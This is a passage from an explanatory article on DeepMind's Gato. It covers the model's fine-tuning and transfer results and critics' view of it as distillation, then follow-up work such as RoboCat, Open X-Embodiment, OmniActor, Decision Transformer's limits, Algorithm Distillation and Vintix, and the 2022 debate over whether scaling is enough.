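All four tests changed the model's weights. A generalist would be more convenient if it could learn a new task from a demonstration in its prompt, as large language models can from a few written examples. Reed and colleagues tried this in early experiments on new environments and found no significant improvement over running Gato without a prompt. They again blame the short context window. This is plausible for tasks with camera images but remains untested for Gato. A longer window would also not guarantee that the model could learn from a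 demonstration in it.

### Ten demonstrations and a new pair of colours

Gato's most impressive fine-tuning results were on the robot arm. For the Skill Generalization version of the stacking benchmark, Reed and colleagues fine-tuned Gato on different numbers of demonstrations with the test shapes. Ten episodes were enough to match the expert, both in simulation and on the real arm. Gato outperformed the expert with 100 or 1,000 episodes, but its performance dropped slightly with 5,000.

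The "expert" in this test was a policy that had learned to stack other shapes in simulation and had no training on the test shapes. It was a baseline for measuring the value of extra data, not the best possible performance on those objects. Lee, Devin and colleagues, who designed the benchmark, had already fine-tuned policies on recordings from the real arm, so the procedure was not new. Still, ten episodes is very little data for a physical robot.

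Larger models needed fewer demonstrations. In simulation, the 79-million-parameter version of Gato was clearly worse than the two larger ones. The 364-million-parameter version got worse after training on a single episode, apparently because it fitted that episode too closely, but recovered with more. Reed and colleagues take the trend as a sign that a bigger network can make better use of what it learned from diverse data. The comparison shows that size helped with adaptation, but it can't show whether diversity did, because all three models had trained on the same mixture.

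DeepMind also tested a new task in which the arm had to stack a blue object on a green one instead of red on blue, using shapes that were not in the pretraining data. A person recorded 500 demonstrations in 2 hours and 45 minutes by steering the arm with a 3D mouse. Adding simulated demonstrations of the same task improved the result, and the best mixture was 10% simulated. After fine-tuning, Gato succeeded 60% of the time. A behavior cloning policy trained from scratch on only this task succeeded once in 200 attempts, or 0.5%. That policy usually moved toward the blue object and sometimes got it on top of the green one, but the stack almost never stayed up.

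The gap between 60% and 0.5% comes from pretraining. Gato had already trained on about 400,000 stacking runs, most of them simulated, with the same arm, gripper and three colours. It had to learn a new goal but could keep most of the movements. This test doesn't show whether the conversation data or the video games contributed.

An appendix to the paper addresses the question more directly, and its results are less favourable to Gato. Reed and colleagues repeated the comparison of pretraining data on the stacking benchmark, in simulation, with the 364-million-parameter network. The version pretrained only on stacking did best overall. After one fine-tuning episode it matched an offline RL agent trained on 35,000 episodes with the test objects, and with more episodes it surpassed that agent. A version pretrained without text or captioned images also beat the one pretrained on the full mixture,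 both before fine-tuning and with plenty of fine-tuning data. Reed and colleagues conclude that Gato may not have used what it learned from text when it adapted to the robot.

Training on the full mixture gave better results in two of the five comparisons, worse results in two, and made no difference in one. One of the worse results was on the only benchmark that also exists as a physical robot task, where easy adaptation would be most useful.

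### A generalist or a drive full of specialists

Some machine learning researchers concluded that Gato was *distillation*, which means training one model to reproduce the behaviour of others. DeepMind had trained hundreds of capable agents, recorded them and trained one network to copy the recordings. On this view, the surprising achievements were those of the original agents. Gato showed that their skills would fit into one set of weights, provided the network could determine from its inputs which skill to use.

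One critic compared Gato to a cloud storage drive that holds all the original agents and a short script that loads the right one for each task. Such a drive could play Atari better than Gato does, walk through mazes and stack blocks, but it would be no more generally intelligent than any other folder of programs. To be more than a drive, Gato would have to do something the separate agents could not, such as learn a new task faster because it had learned the others.

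Gato's training recordings came from fewer sources than its 604 tasks suggest. A single agent produced the recordings for all 254 DeepMind Lab levels, and a single hand-written program produced those for the 46 BabyAI levels. Together they account for 300 of the 596 control tasks. Much of Gato's versatility therefore already existed in the systems that produced its training data.

The comparison also suggests an experiment missing from the Gato paper. For a new task, an engineer who had the separate agents would fine-tune the one trained on the most similar task. This avoids training Gato, and each fine-tuning step usually takes less compute because most of the separate agents are smaller. On the four held-out tasks, Reed and colleagues compared their pretrained models with one another and with random weights, which are a weak baseline when hundreds of trained agents are available. They did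 not include a fine-tuned specialist in the comparison.

Other objections concerned efficiency. DQN, which had far smaller networks, learned each game by trial and error, without demonstrations, using only the last four frames. It needed about a quarter as much play per game as the agents that produced Gato's data. This is a good reason to doubt that playing Atari with a billion parameters is remarkable in itself, but it is weaker as an argument about generality. The newer agents used their extra play to reach much higher scores than DQN, and comparing efficiency doesn't show whether training on one task helped with another.

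The same critique asked for several further experiments:

- more held-out tasks, including some from outside the training domains and more than one Atari game
- a comparison of Gato with its experts on number of parameters and on computation per action, which would show whether it was at least an efficient way to compress them
- a version pretrained on everything except images, to find out how much of the transfer came from learning to process pictures
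- tests of how early in the network one can read off which task it is performing, since an early and clean signal would suggest separate skills behind a switch

Where pretraining helped, its content seems to have mattered. Another possible explanation for whatever transfer remained is that almost any training may move random weights into a range from which further training goes faster, which would help with a new task without any knowledge carrying over. The cart and pole results are some evidence against this. Pretraining on text and images should have had the same effect, but it brought no benefit on that task and hurt performance on the assembly task.

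Critics overstated how negative the paper's transfer results were. They called the results mostly or entirely negative and said that control improved when DeepMind dropped the other data. That was true of block stacking, but the full mixture did best on the cart and pole and the assembly task.

### What the drive leaves out

Defenders of Gato replied that the original experts often can't be saved to a drive and used in place of a single model. A sequence model needs only recordings, which may come from a person, a search program far too slow to use in practice, or an agent that has been deleted or that its owner won't share. They may also come from a program that works only in a simulator, where it can look up facts that no sensor would supply.

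Behaviour cloning turns recordings into a policy whether or not the demonstrator can be run again, and a model of this kind may even outdo its demonstrators. Gato's own data include demonstrators that could not simply be put on the drive and run. The BabyAI program needed extra information about each level, but Gato came close to the program's score without it. In the blue-on-green task, the demonstrator was a person with a 3D mouse. The drive might still have been competitive there, since it would hold the policy that stacked red on blue, and fine-tuning that policy on the 500 new demonstrations was an obvious alternative.

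This answers the charge that Gato was useless, but it doesn't show that training on many tasks helped, because 604 separately cloned policies would have the same advantage. Defenders weren't surprised that a network of 1.2 billion parameters showed little transfer across a few hundred tasks, and they expected much more from a larger model trained longer on more tasks. If that happened, one model would do better on new tasks than a drive full of specialists, and the comparison to one would no longer hold.

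A comment on *DeepMind's generalist AI, Gato* defended Gato by analogy with language models. GPT-1 held almost no records when used without fine-tuning, and specialised systems often beat GPT-2. Both would have looked like dead ends if judged by those scores. The commenter thought the right question about Gato was "whether it scales and has easily-overcome problems". One such problem is forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. Because Gato learns from stored recordings, its trainers can easily prevent this by mixing old data with the new.

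The sceptics questioned whether training on everything would ever be the best use of a given amount of computing. They did not deny that Gato would improve with size, as nearly all models did by 2022. Pretraining can cover a single closely related task, a collection of similar tasks, or every task available. Someone with a larger budget could spend it on more data from similar tasks instead of adding distant ones. Based on the evidence in the Gato paper, the sceptics expected the best choice to lie somewhere between the two extremes.

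The central question is whether the gain from training on varied tasks grows with model size, and the analogy with GPT does not settle it. A legal contract and a recipe share grammar, vocabulary and a good deal of world knowledge, but it is much less clear what a joystick press in Boxing shares with the torque on a robot's wrist. The decisive experiment would have compared broad and narrow pretraining at several model sizes. Reed and colleagues did not run it; they varied the data at only one model size, and the model size with only one set of data.

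### Later tests on games and robots

Lee and colleagues had more encouraging results with Atari in the same month. They pretrained their Multi-Game Decision Transformer on 41 games and fine-tuned it on five others, including Pong and Ms. Pac-Man, with 1% of the usual data for each. It learned the new games better than a network trained from scratch, but that network used CQL, a different learning method, so not all of the difference is due to pretraining. Even so, the finding makes Gato's result on Boxing look less like proof that Atari games cannot help one another. The experiment did not test whether training on text or robot data would help with Atari.

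RoboCat, DeepMind's successor to Gato, dropped the video games and conversations and trained on robot arms. In *Takeaways from DeepMind's RoboCat Paper* (2023), a roboticist at the company 1X guesses that the team wanted to study transfer under more controlled conditions, because it had been very unclear whether Gato's vision and Atari data helped with its robot tasks. The commentary recommends that anyone who finds no transfer between tasks first pretrain on something closer to the target.

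RoboCat covered 253 tasks on several simulated and real robot arms. Some arms take more numbers to control than others, so the model outputs more or fewer tokens, which Gato's format had already allowed. According to the commentary, RoboCat showed that training on the arms together could also bring some positive transfer.

The RoboCat team also tested how well models pretrained on internet images, rather than robot data, could learn robot tasks. They fine-tuned 59 such vision models and chose the best two for tests on real arms. These two did reasonably well in simulation but badly on the real arms, where RoboCat did far better. Internet images were evidently a poor substitute for recordings of robots, which supports the sceptics' view that related data matter most. However, *Takeaways* points out that nobody trained a network from random weights on the same 1,000 demonstrations, and speculates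 that it might have done as well as the worst of the vision models. Without that control, it's hard to say how much the internet images contributed.

In an experiment described in RoboCat's appendix, a 400-million-parameter model had to insert gears on a board. The board always stayed in one place in the simulator but moved around in the recordings from the real arm. On the real arm, the model succeeded 38% of the time with a moving board. When the researchers fixed the board at the centre of the workspace, success rose to 64%, although the model had no real recordings with a fixed board. Practice in the simulator probably carried over wherever the real task resembled it.

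Another possible reason was that the people who recorded the real demonstrations tended to leave the board near the centre, giving the model more practice there. To check, the researchers trained policies on the insertion task alone. These did about equally well with a fixed and a moving board, which counts against this explanation. A larger model also trained on the rest of RoboCat's tasks showed a smaller gap between the two conditions. *Takeaways from DeepMind's RoboCat Paper* describes this as consistent with transfer but says it would have been good to see the reverse experiment, moving the simulated board to test whether the real arm benefits.

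Its author also acknowledges that such measurements are fragile. Whether the board is bolted to the table may matter more than any of the design choices under study, and a second lab using a bin of a different size would probably get different results. That caution applies equally to Gato's 60% and RoboCat's 64%.

Open X-Embodiment, a 2023 collaboration of 21 institutions, came closest to the experiment that Gato lacked. It pooled recordings from 22 kinds of robot, and the researchers trained a small model and a very large one on the data from nine robot arms. At five labs with little data of their own, the small model, RT-1-X, succeeded about 50% more often on average than the methods those labs had been using. On robots with plenty of data, it did no better than the same network trained on one robot, apparently because it was too small to absorb such varied data. RT-2-X, with 55 billion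 parameters, did outperform the single-robot network on those robots.

This is good evidence for the defenders' claim that broader data can start to help once a model is large enough. But RT-2-X also began with pretraining on web images and text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. A second comparison held the 55-billion-parameter network fixed and changed only the robot data. The researchers asked one robot to perform skills that appeared in another robot's recordings but not in its own. Success was 27% with the first robot's data alone and 76% with the pooled data. Success fell to 43% when they removed the second robot's recordings from the pool, so knowledge had clearly passed from one robot to the other. On unfamiliar objects and backgrounds, however, the model trained on the first robot's data alone did about as well as the one trained on the pooled data.

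The sceptics can accept all of this. The robot data behind both models came only from arms moving objects, so the mixture sits in the middle of their scale, among similar tasks. Separate policies stored together would still have missed the gain, because a policy trained only on one robot's recordings can't learn from another's. For related robots, one shared model is therefore more than a convenient way to store many policies. These results don't show whether the benefit extends to tasks as different as Gato's.

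JAT covers the right range of domains but adds little evidence about transfer between tasks, because Gallouédec and colleagues' controlled comparison varied the weight of the observation loss, not the mix of tasks. The small benefit they found is transfer within a task.

### Clicking and grasping

In a direct test of distant tasks, *OmniActor* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained one model both to operate computer screens and to control a robot arm. It started from Qwen2-VL, an openly available model for images and text, and took its robot tasks from LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. In both kinds of task, the model receives a picture and a written instruction and outputs an action, but the actions have little in common. On a screen, the model writes an operation such as "click" and a position. For the arm, it outputs six numbers for the movement of the hand and one for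 the gripper, each sorted into bins much as in Gato.

When Yang and colleagues simply mixed the two datasets, performance dropped in a model that had already learned a great deal from images and text. This sort of interference may have lowered Gato's Atari scores.

Yang and colleagues then looked at where in the network the conflict arose. If screen data and robot data push a layer's weights in the same direction during training, sharing that layer should help both. The directions agreed much more in layers near the input than in layers near the output. They suggest that understanding a picture and an instruction is useful for both kinds of task, but that producing a click and producing a hand movement require different calculations.

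So the designers shared the early layers and gave each kind of task its own later ones. This model did better than versions trained on screens alone or on robots alone. Each example still passes through only one set of later layers, so the improvement did not come from more computation per action. Distant tasks helped each other, but only after the designers chose which parts of the network to keep separate.

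OmniActor gives each side of the argument over Gato some support. Gato shared every layer of its transformer among all its tasks, and OmniActor suggests that this wastes some of the benefit of training on them together and can even make performance worse. The defenders were right that a shared model can gain from quite different kinds of experience. But OmniActor needs each task to be labeled as involving a screen or a robot so that it can use the matching layers. The later half of the model is in effect two specialists with a switch between them, which is fairly close to the drive and its script.

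The pattern of sharing near the input fits some of the earlier results. Training on photographs and captions helped Gato in the natural-looking mazes of DeepMind Lab, and RoboCat's image encoder worked best on new material when it was trained on both photographs and images from several simulators. The cart-and-pole task fits less well, because it has no images and still gained from the full mixture. Gato may have learned something from that mixture about how simulated bodies respond to force, or about reading numbers from its own encoding. The four starting points that Reed and colleagues compared do not separate these possibilities. Finding out would have required a model pretrained on all the control data except the Control Suite.

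## Can the model do better than the agents it copies?

Imitation has another limit, which is that even a perfect clone scores only as well as its demonstrators did on average. On the two-button machine, where the stored games mix expert and lazy play, that average is 3 points out of 4. Sharing one network among many tasks, as Gato and OmniActor do, does not remove this limit. If nothing else could, someone would have to build a good specialist for every task before a generalist could learn it.

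The limit isn't quite strict. Suppose a player knows the correct button but slips on one press in five, so averages 3.2 points. A clone of that player gives the correct button a probability of 0.8. Gato's program draws actions at random from such probabilities, but a program that always chose the most likely press would score 4. This removes occasional mistakes but can't correct the lazy player, who makes the same mistake under every red lamp. To go further, the model needs information about which recorded behaviour was good, or new behaviour to learn from.

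### Copying only the best episodes

A filter like Gato's is the simplest way to use that information. To test how much a filter achieves by itself, Chen and colleagues sorted the recorded episodes by return and trained models to imitate only the best 10%, 25% or 40%, a method they call *percentile cloning*. In the table, a score of 100 matches an expert on the simulated robots and a professional gamer on Atari.

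| Data | Clone all | Clone best 40% | Clone best 25% | Clone best 10% | Decision Transformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper, medium | 63.9 | 65.3 | 65.2 | 65.9 | 67.6 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 27.6 | 31.0 | 58.6 | 70.6 | 82.7 |
| Average of eight simulated-robot datasets | 39.5 | 49.4 | 52.7 | 56.7 | 56.1 |
| Breakout | 138.9 | 108.2 | 73.5 | 28.5 | 267.5 |
| Pong | 85.2 | 72.7 | 13.3 | 2.5 | 106.1 |

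On the simulated robots, cloning only the best tenth of the data worked as well as Decision Transformer, even though the cloning model's sequence contained no returns. All of the average gain from filtering came from the medium-replay data. The medium data vary much less in quality, so there was little to gain from filtering them.

On Atari, the filter hurt performance because the datasets were small and the best tenth was too little to learn from. Filtering discards everything a model could learn about the game from bad episodes, which matters most when data are scarce. Chen and colleagues also consider percentile cloning a diagnostic rather than a practical method, because finding the best percentage requires running every candidate policy in the environment.

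### Asking for a high return

Decision Transformer keeps every episode and lets the user ask for a high return. This goes wrong when the outcome depends on chance. Suppose action A pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, while action B always pays 5, and the recorded players chose each action half the time. As Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) show in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, a model trained on unlimited data learns

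P(action | return) = P(action) · P(return | action) / P(return)

Given a return of 10, the probability of A is 0.5 · 0.1 / 0.05, or 1. The model therefore picks A every time and earns 1 on average, when it could have earned 5. Its prediction is correct, since everyone who earned 10 had picked A. But nine in ten of the players who picked A earned nothing, and they don't affect the prediction because their return wasn't 10.

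Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) tested this in *You Can't Count on Luck*. One of their environments offers two gambles and a safe action that always gives a reward of 1. One gamble also gives 1 half the time, but its average reward is −2.5. With a target of 1, the ideal return-conditioned model takes that gamble a third of the time and averages −0.17. In their experiment, Decision Transformer reached only −0.02 even with the best target, while CQL, the value-based method, scored a perfect 1.

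They also used a simplified version of 2048, a sliding-tile puzzle in which new tiles appear at random. Decision Transformer won 57% of its games and CQL 70%. Increasing the training data from 5% of the store to all 5 million frames made no difference to Decision Transformer. (The results for a third game, Connect Four, are unclear, because the paper gives Decision Transformer's best average as 0.8 in a table and as no more than 0.2 in the text.)

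A user could avoid the problem in the choice between A and B by asking for 5. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a case in which no target works. Two actions each give a reward of either 1 or 0. The good action gives a reward of 1 in 90% of cases and the bad one in 10%, but the recorded players chose the bad one 90% of the time. Each action therefore accounts for half of the episodes with a reward of 1, so a model given a target of 1 chooses each action half the time. Its average reward is 0.5, compared with 0.18 for the players and 0.9 for always choosing the good action.

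Brandfonbrener and colleagues also prove a guarantee. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, then

target − average return earned ≤ ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

where ε is the largest chance that the environment departs from its usual response at any step, α is the share of recorded episodes that earned the target, and H is the number of steps. When ε is zero, the model earns exactly what the user asked for, provided that some recorded episode earned it too. With the payments for A and B rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, ε is 0.1 and α is 0.05 for the top target. The bound is then 2.2, which is more than the highest possible return and so guarantees nothing.

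Atari games and simulated robots are nearly deterministic, which Paster and colleagues argue has hidden the flaw. They prove that a model of this kind can reliably meet a target only if knowing that an episode met the target doesn't help predict what the environment did. Knowing that a player who chose A ended up with 10 does help, because it reveals that the gamble succeeded.

Their remedy, ESPER, sorts the episodes into groups. It trains one network to assign the groups and another to predict the environment's next state, and it penalises the first network whenever its group labels improve the second's predictions. The groups then reflect what the players did rather than how lucky they were. ESPER replaces each episode's return with its group's average, so every episode with A counts as 1 and every episode with B as 5. It won 81% of its games of 2048, but it needs a fairly good model of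 the environment, and its two opposed networks can be hard to train.

### Better than the data on 41 games

The Multi-Game Decision Transformer gives the best evidence that asking for a high return can work. Its rule for choosing a high but plausible return is to pick one with probability proportional to

P(return | history) · exp(κ · (return − lowest) / (highest − lowest))

Lee and colleagues set κ to 10. Returns in their model run from −20 to 100, so a return 28 points higher than another gets about ten times as much extra weight. The model then predicts an action to go with the return it picked.

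Lee and colleagues' model reached 126% of human performance, compared with 101% for its training data. Those data include beginners' games, so a higher overall score doesn't show that the model beat the best play in them. Lee and colleagues therefore compared the model's best three runs on each game with the highest score in the data, and found large improvements on a number of games. Return conditioning accounts for part of the success, since the same kind of network did worse without it on 31 of the 41 games.

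They also tested training on only the best 10% of episodes, using smaller models with 40 million parameters. This filter improved plain cloning but made the Decision Transformer worse, and the Decision Transformer trained on all the episodes beat the filtered clone. It evidently learned something about how Atari games work from the poorly played episodes.

Picking only plausible returns doesn't solve the problem of luck. In the choice between A and B, with returns from 0 to 10, this rule would pick a return of 10 about 94% of the time and get an average return of about 1.25. The rule works on Atari because chance plays a small part in those games.

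### Joining parts of different episodes

Return conditioning also has trouble with stitching, or combining parts of different episodes, even when nothing is random. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example with two sets of recordings. In the first, players start at one location, and half of them walk to a junction, where they always take the wrong turn and earn nothing. In the second, players start somewhere else, reach the same junction, take the correct turn and earn 1. The recordings contain both halves of a good route from the first location. But no episode from the first location earned 1, so a target of 1 matches nothing in the data, and a target of 0 leads to the wrong turn.

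A value-based method learns from the second set that the junction is worth 1 and passes that value back to the first location. A return-conditioned model learns from whole episodes and never links the first location to that value.

A longer history makes the failure worse. If the user changed the target to 1 at the junction, a model that takes in only the current location would turn correctly. Decision Transformer also takes in earlier steps, and every player with that history turned the wrong way. On Atari, this context helped by identifying which kind of player the model was continuing, but here it leads the model to continue a bad player.

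In a simulated version of this task, Decision Transformer failed completely, while a simpler network that conditioned on the current position and target return did nearly as well as the value-based methods. The simpler network also failed when the researchers added recordings that led away from the goal. On standard benchmarks, value-based methods did better on most of the datasets that Brandfonbrener and colleagues tried. Return conditioning did best on a small set of good but imperfect human demonstrations, where the value-based methods were less stable.

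### Copying a learner instead of an expert

A filter and a target return both select from behaviour that is already in the data. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), a DeepMind team, took a different approach in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, which appeared five months after Gato. They trained a transformer to predict the actions of RL agents over the whole course of their learning, from the first clumsy attempts to the finished policy. The loss is the same as in cloning:

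loss = − Σ log P(action | all earlier observations, actions and rewards)

The difference is that the history includes rewards and covers several episodes. Suppose the data contain the records of thousands of learners, each on a two-button machine with unknown wiring. A record often begins with something like "red, right, 0 points; red, left, 1 point" and continues with correct presses. To predict these records well, the model has to learn that learners usually switch buttons after a press that earns nothing. When it plays a new machine, it also switches after a miss. Because it has learned how to learn from rewards, it improves without any change to its weights.

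Copying a learner also avoids most of the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described. Unlike an expert, a learner starts with no information about the wiring, and its actions depend only on experience that is also available to the model, at least as far back as the context window reaches.

Laskin and colleagues tested the method on tasks that require exploration. In Dark Room, the player has 20 steps to find an invisible goal on a 9-by-9 grid. In Dark Key-to-Door, it must find an invisible key and then an invisible door, which gives 6,561 combinations of locations, most of them absent from the training data. In Watermaze, it looks for a hidden platform using camera images. The model improved over successive episodes in all three. Laskin and colleagues also trained the same network on expert episodes only. This version is similar to Gato, except that it receives rewards, and it failed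 to explore in most of the tasks. Experts walk straight to the goal, so their records contain no examples of searching.

In one experiment, researchers filled the context windows of two networks with Dark Room episodes from a policy somewhere between random and expert. The network trained on data from expert agents roughly matched that policy's performance, while the one trained on data from agents that were still learning improved on it until its play was nearly optimal.

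The transformer also learned faster than the algorithm it had copied. In one test, the researchers kept only every tenth episode of each learner's record, which made the recorded progress ten times as fast, and the transformer trained on these records improved faster than the original learner. Its final performance was still slightly below that of the agents in the data. The method can therefore beat a learner partway through its training, but these experiments don't show it exceeding the learner's final performance.

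The main obstacle is memory. The model needed about two to four episodes in its context window to learn a nearly optimal algorithm, which was feasible because the episodes lasted at most 50 steps. A single stacking episode on the robot arm would fill Gato's window about 60 times over. A longer window alone would not have been enough, because Gato's data contained no rewards and showed mostly good play.

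### From small grids to many kinds of task

Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2025) applied Algorithm Distillation to a much wider range of tasks in *Vintix*. Recording real learners on every task is expensive, so they faked the records. They took a finished expert and mixed its actions with random noise:

action = (1 − ε) · expert's action + ε · random action

They lowered ε gradually from 1 to 0, producing a record that looks like a learner improving from random to expert play. But unlike a real learner, the noisy expert knows the task from the start, so some risk of self-delusion may return.

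The model had 300 million parameters and trained on 87 tasks with simulated bodies, hands and industrial controls. On those tasks it performed poorly at first but came close to its demonstrators after some practice. It also coped with moderate changes in gravity and drag. It usually failed at entirely new tasks. It reached 47% of the expert score at unlocking a door, performed at random level when picking an object out of a bin, and did worse than random on a task with a kettle. Polubarov and colleagues list outperforming the demonstrators among the unsolved problems.

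In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) trained their successor model, which has 928 million parameters, on 209 tasks and held out 46 more. The model now learns to predict what the demonstrator would do in a new situation, given a shuffled set of steps from the noisy records, instead of copying the noisy actions. This is close to DAgger, except that the unfamiliar situations come from random noise rather than the model's own play.

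The new model did far better on unfamiliar tasks. Given some expert demonstrations in its context window, it scored between 78% and 102% of the demonstrator's level on held-out tasks in four of the ten domains, which cover driving, building energy and other control problems. In eight domains it did about as well without demonstrations. It did worse without them in the other two, which both involve handling objects, and Polubarov and colleagues conclude that such models are still weak at exploring. The model also needs separate input and output layers for each group of similar tasks, so it can't work in a completely new domain.

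These are large gains in adaptability, but they don't raise the limit that the demonstrator's performance sets. *Vintix II* trains its model to predict the demonstrator's actions, and a model that predicted them perfectly would score 100%, the same as the demonstrator.

### Learning from new experience

When the recordings leave out an action, an agent has to try it to find out what reward it brings. A model trained with Algorithm Distillation tries such actions at run time, but it loses what it learns once that information leaves the context window.

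DeepMind's RoboCat learned partly from its own practice. For each new task, people first recorded 100 to 1,000 demonstrations by steering a robot arm. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of RoboCat on these demonstrations, and the copy then practised the task about 10,000 times on average. The researchers added the demonstrations and practice runs to the main dataset and trained a new RoboCat on all of it.

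An early version succeeded in 36% of its attempts at unfamiliar tasks after fine-tuning on 500 demonstrations of each. A later version more than doubled that rate, but it had also trained on a greater variety of tasks, so its own practice explains only part of the improvement.

RoboCat still learned by prediction. Its instructions are pictures of the finished task, so even a failed attempt can serve as a correct example of how to reach the arrangement it ended in. This is return conditioning with a picture in place of a number, and Paster and colleagues warn that it has the same weakness, because a final state can also result from luck.

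Online RL goes further by adjusting the weights to raise the return. In *Accelerating Transformers in Online RL*, Zelezetsky, Kovalev and Panov (2025) explain that this is difficult with transformers because their training easily becomes unstable when the data keep changing. They first train a smaller, more stable network by trial and error while the transformer learns to copy it. The transformer then acts for itself and is trained to prefer actions with higher estimated returns. A network called the *critic* makes these estimates. They report that this method cut training time by up to half on tasks with camera images.

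The first stage clones the demonstrators, so their performance limits the model's. The second stage can exceed that limit because the transformer can try actions that no demonstrator took and keep those that earn more reward. This stage also reintroduces the value estimates, and their errors, that Decision Transformer was meant to avoid.

Other methods mix prediction and RL more closely. Online Decision Transformer continues to train on stored data while it collects new episodes, which keeps the training stable. Policy-Agnostic RL uses a critic to find better actions, then trains the model to predict them with ordinary supervised learning. Zelezetsky and colleagues credit it with the first successful fine-tuning of large pretrained robot transformers in the real world.

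Filtering, return conditioning and RoboCat's practice loop are still pure prediction, in that no part of their training pushes the weights toward higher reward. Reward or success only determines which data the model sees and how that data is labelled. The Multi-Game Decision Transformer adds a mild preference for high returns when it runs, and online RL makes reward the training objective. Algorithm Distillation is harder to classify because its loss is as purely predictive as Gato's, but it predicts the behaviour of an algorithm that seeks reward, and the trained model continues to seek reward in new tasks. The training loss alone therefore doesn't show whether a model will pursue a goal when it runs.

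## The forecast that scale would be enough, and what was built instead

Gato learned only by imitation, but Reed and colleagues saw no reason in principle why reinforcement learning could not be added. They based their forecast mainly on scale, expecting performance on every task, including conversation, to rise with more parameters, data and computing power. They concluded that scaling up and refining "this same basic approach" could produce a useful general-purpose agent.

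### Evidence from three model sizes

DeepMind trained Gato at three sizes, with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters, and plotted each version's performance over the course of training. The researchers calculated a single score by averaging the expert scores within each domain and then averaging the domains. The 254 DeepMind Lab levels together therefore carry the same weight as the one Sokoban task, which makes this a fairer summary than the count of 450 tasks. Larger models scored higher after the same number of training tokens.

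This suggests that Gato was too small for its data, but three sizes spanning a factor of 15 are not much to extrapolate from. OpenAI's 2020 study of language models, which Reed and colleagues cite in favour of scaling, compared networks whose sizes differed by a factor of more than a million. Comparing models at equal token counts also favours the large ones, because a network with 15 times the parameters does roughly 15 times as much calculation per token. The scores also come from tasks in the training data, so a larger Gato could have matched its experts on all of them without getting better at anything new. The paper's only evidence on how size affects adaptation came from block stacking, where the larger versions needed fewer demonstrations.

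Training Gato was cheap. Lennart Heim, who studies the computing power behind AI, estimated the cost at $49,152, based on 256 chips running for four days at $2 per chip-hour, Google's on-demand rental rate. The estimate covers a single training run and excludes salaries, failed experiments and the agents that produced the data. Heim put the cost of PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters from the same spring, at more than $11 million. He calculated that PaLM's computing budget could have trained a model 106 times the size of Gato, or about 125 billion parameters.

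Data would have been harder to find. Heim's calculation uses DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling laws for language models, which call for about 20 training tokens per parameter, so a model with 125 billion parameters would need about 2.5 trillion. DeepMind had only 1.5 trillion control tokens. Text could have made up the difference, but then the larger model would have been mostly a language model.

Reed and colleagues acknowledged that no web-scale dataset of actions existed. They pointed to logs of online games, recordings of human drivers, and video sites, which have plenty of footage but no record of which buttons people pressed. In June 2022, OpenAI showed one way to recover the missing button presses. It paid people to play about 2,000 hours of Minecraft while a program recorded their key presses, trained a model to infer the presses from the video, and used that model to label 70,000 hours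 of footage from the web. Reed and colleagues also noted that their own method can draw on trained agents in simulators, which can produce as much good data as anyone wants. This works only for tasks that someone has already simulated and solved.

### "The Game is Over"

In an opinion piece on 13 May 2022, the day after Gato's release, The Next Web (2022) compared the model to a console that stores 600 games and found nothing in the paper that pointed toward artificial general intelligence (AGI). Nando de Freitas, who had overseen the Gato project, replied on Twitter: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!"

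The rest of de Freitas's message listed what remained to be done: making models bigger, safer, more efficient and faster, with smarter memory, more modalities, "innovative data" and "on/offline", which presumably refers to learning from live experience as well as from records. He wrote that solving these problems would deliver AGI. Cuthbertson (2022), in *‘The Game is Over’*, reported that de Freitas answered "Far still" when another researcher asked how far Gato was from passing a real Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person.

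Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, replied within days in *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*. He called the position "Scaling-Uber-Alles", though he conceded that this was not entirely fair because de Freitas knew that size alone would not be enough. His main argument was that Gato, like GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2, mixed impressive output with mistakes no person would make, such as failing to draw a red cube on top of a blue one. He thought such failures had persisted in neural networks since 1988, despite enormous increases in size, and called for ideas from linguistics, psychology and philosophy. He also argued that success on some problems does not guarantee that the same strategy will solve the rest.

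Murray Shanahan, a senior scientist at DeepMind and a colleague of de Freitas, also had doubts. He wrote "Maybe scaling is enough. Maybe", The Decoder reported, but he saw little in Gato to suggest that scaling alone would lead to human-level generalisation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, expected new concepts to be necessary, according to VentureBeat, although he thought some of them might be close.

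Later in 2022 Marcus described three ways scaling could fail: the world might run out of data, it might run out of computing power, or larger models might be no better at some important tasks. As evidence for the third, he cited a test of whether models understand implied meaning. For example, if someone asks whether you left fingerprints and you answer "I wore gloves", the listener should understand "no". The best model scored 80.6%, and for most models size made little difference.

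### Forecasts of a larger Gato

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told the interviewer Lex Fridman in the summer of 2022 that Gato could be scaled up "massively more" and that the company was in the middle of doing so. Branwen posted the passage online under the name gwern.

In 2022, a participant on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety is a regular subject, asked what would happen if Gato, its training data and the diversity of that data all grew by a factor of 10, 100 or 1,000. A forecaster gave a 95% probability that nobody would build the 100-fold version, and 99.9% for the 1,000-fold version, because the training data would be too hard to produce. The forecaster thought developers would have to find a different way of getting data. If someone did build the largest version, the forecaster saw a 50% chance that it could handle, perhaps after quick fine-tuning, almost any problem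 of the length it had trained on.

The qualification about length matters because an agent that could do AI research by imitation would need recordings of researchers at work over weeks or months, and the forecaster doubted that enough people would agree to be recorded in such detail. Another participant guessed that something like a 1,000-fold increase might be enough for general intelligence, with the length of the training tasks as the remaining limit.

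The discussion *What will the scaled up GATO look like?* produced more detailed predictions later that year. One commenter expected a second Gato with 5 to 50 billion parameters, a context window two to four times as long, and no significant new algorithms. Another commenter looked two years ahead and imagined a trillion parameters, a window of about 40,000 tokens, and a model that could operate a computer, generate video and win a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This commenter thought learning new Atari games as fast as a person would probably require RL.

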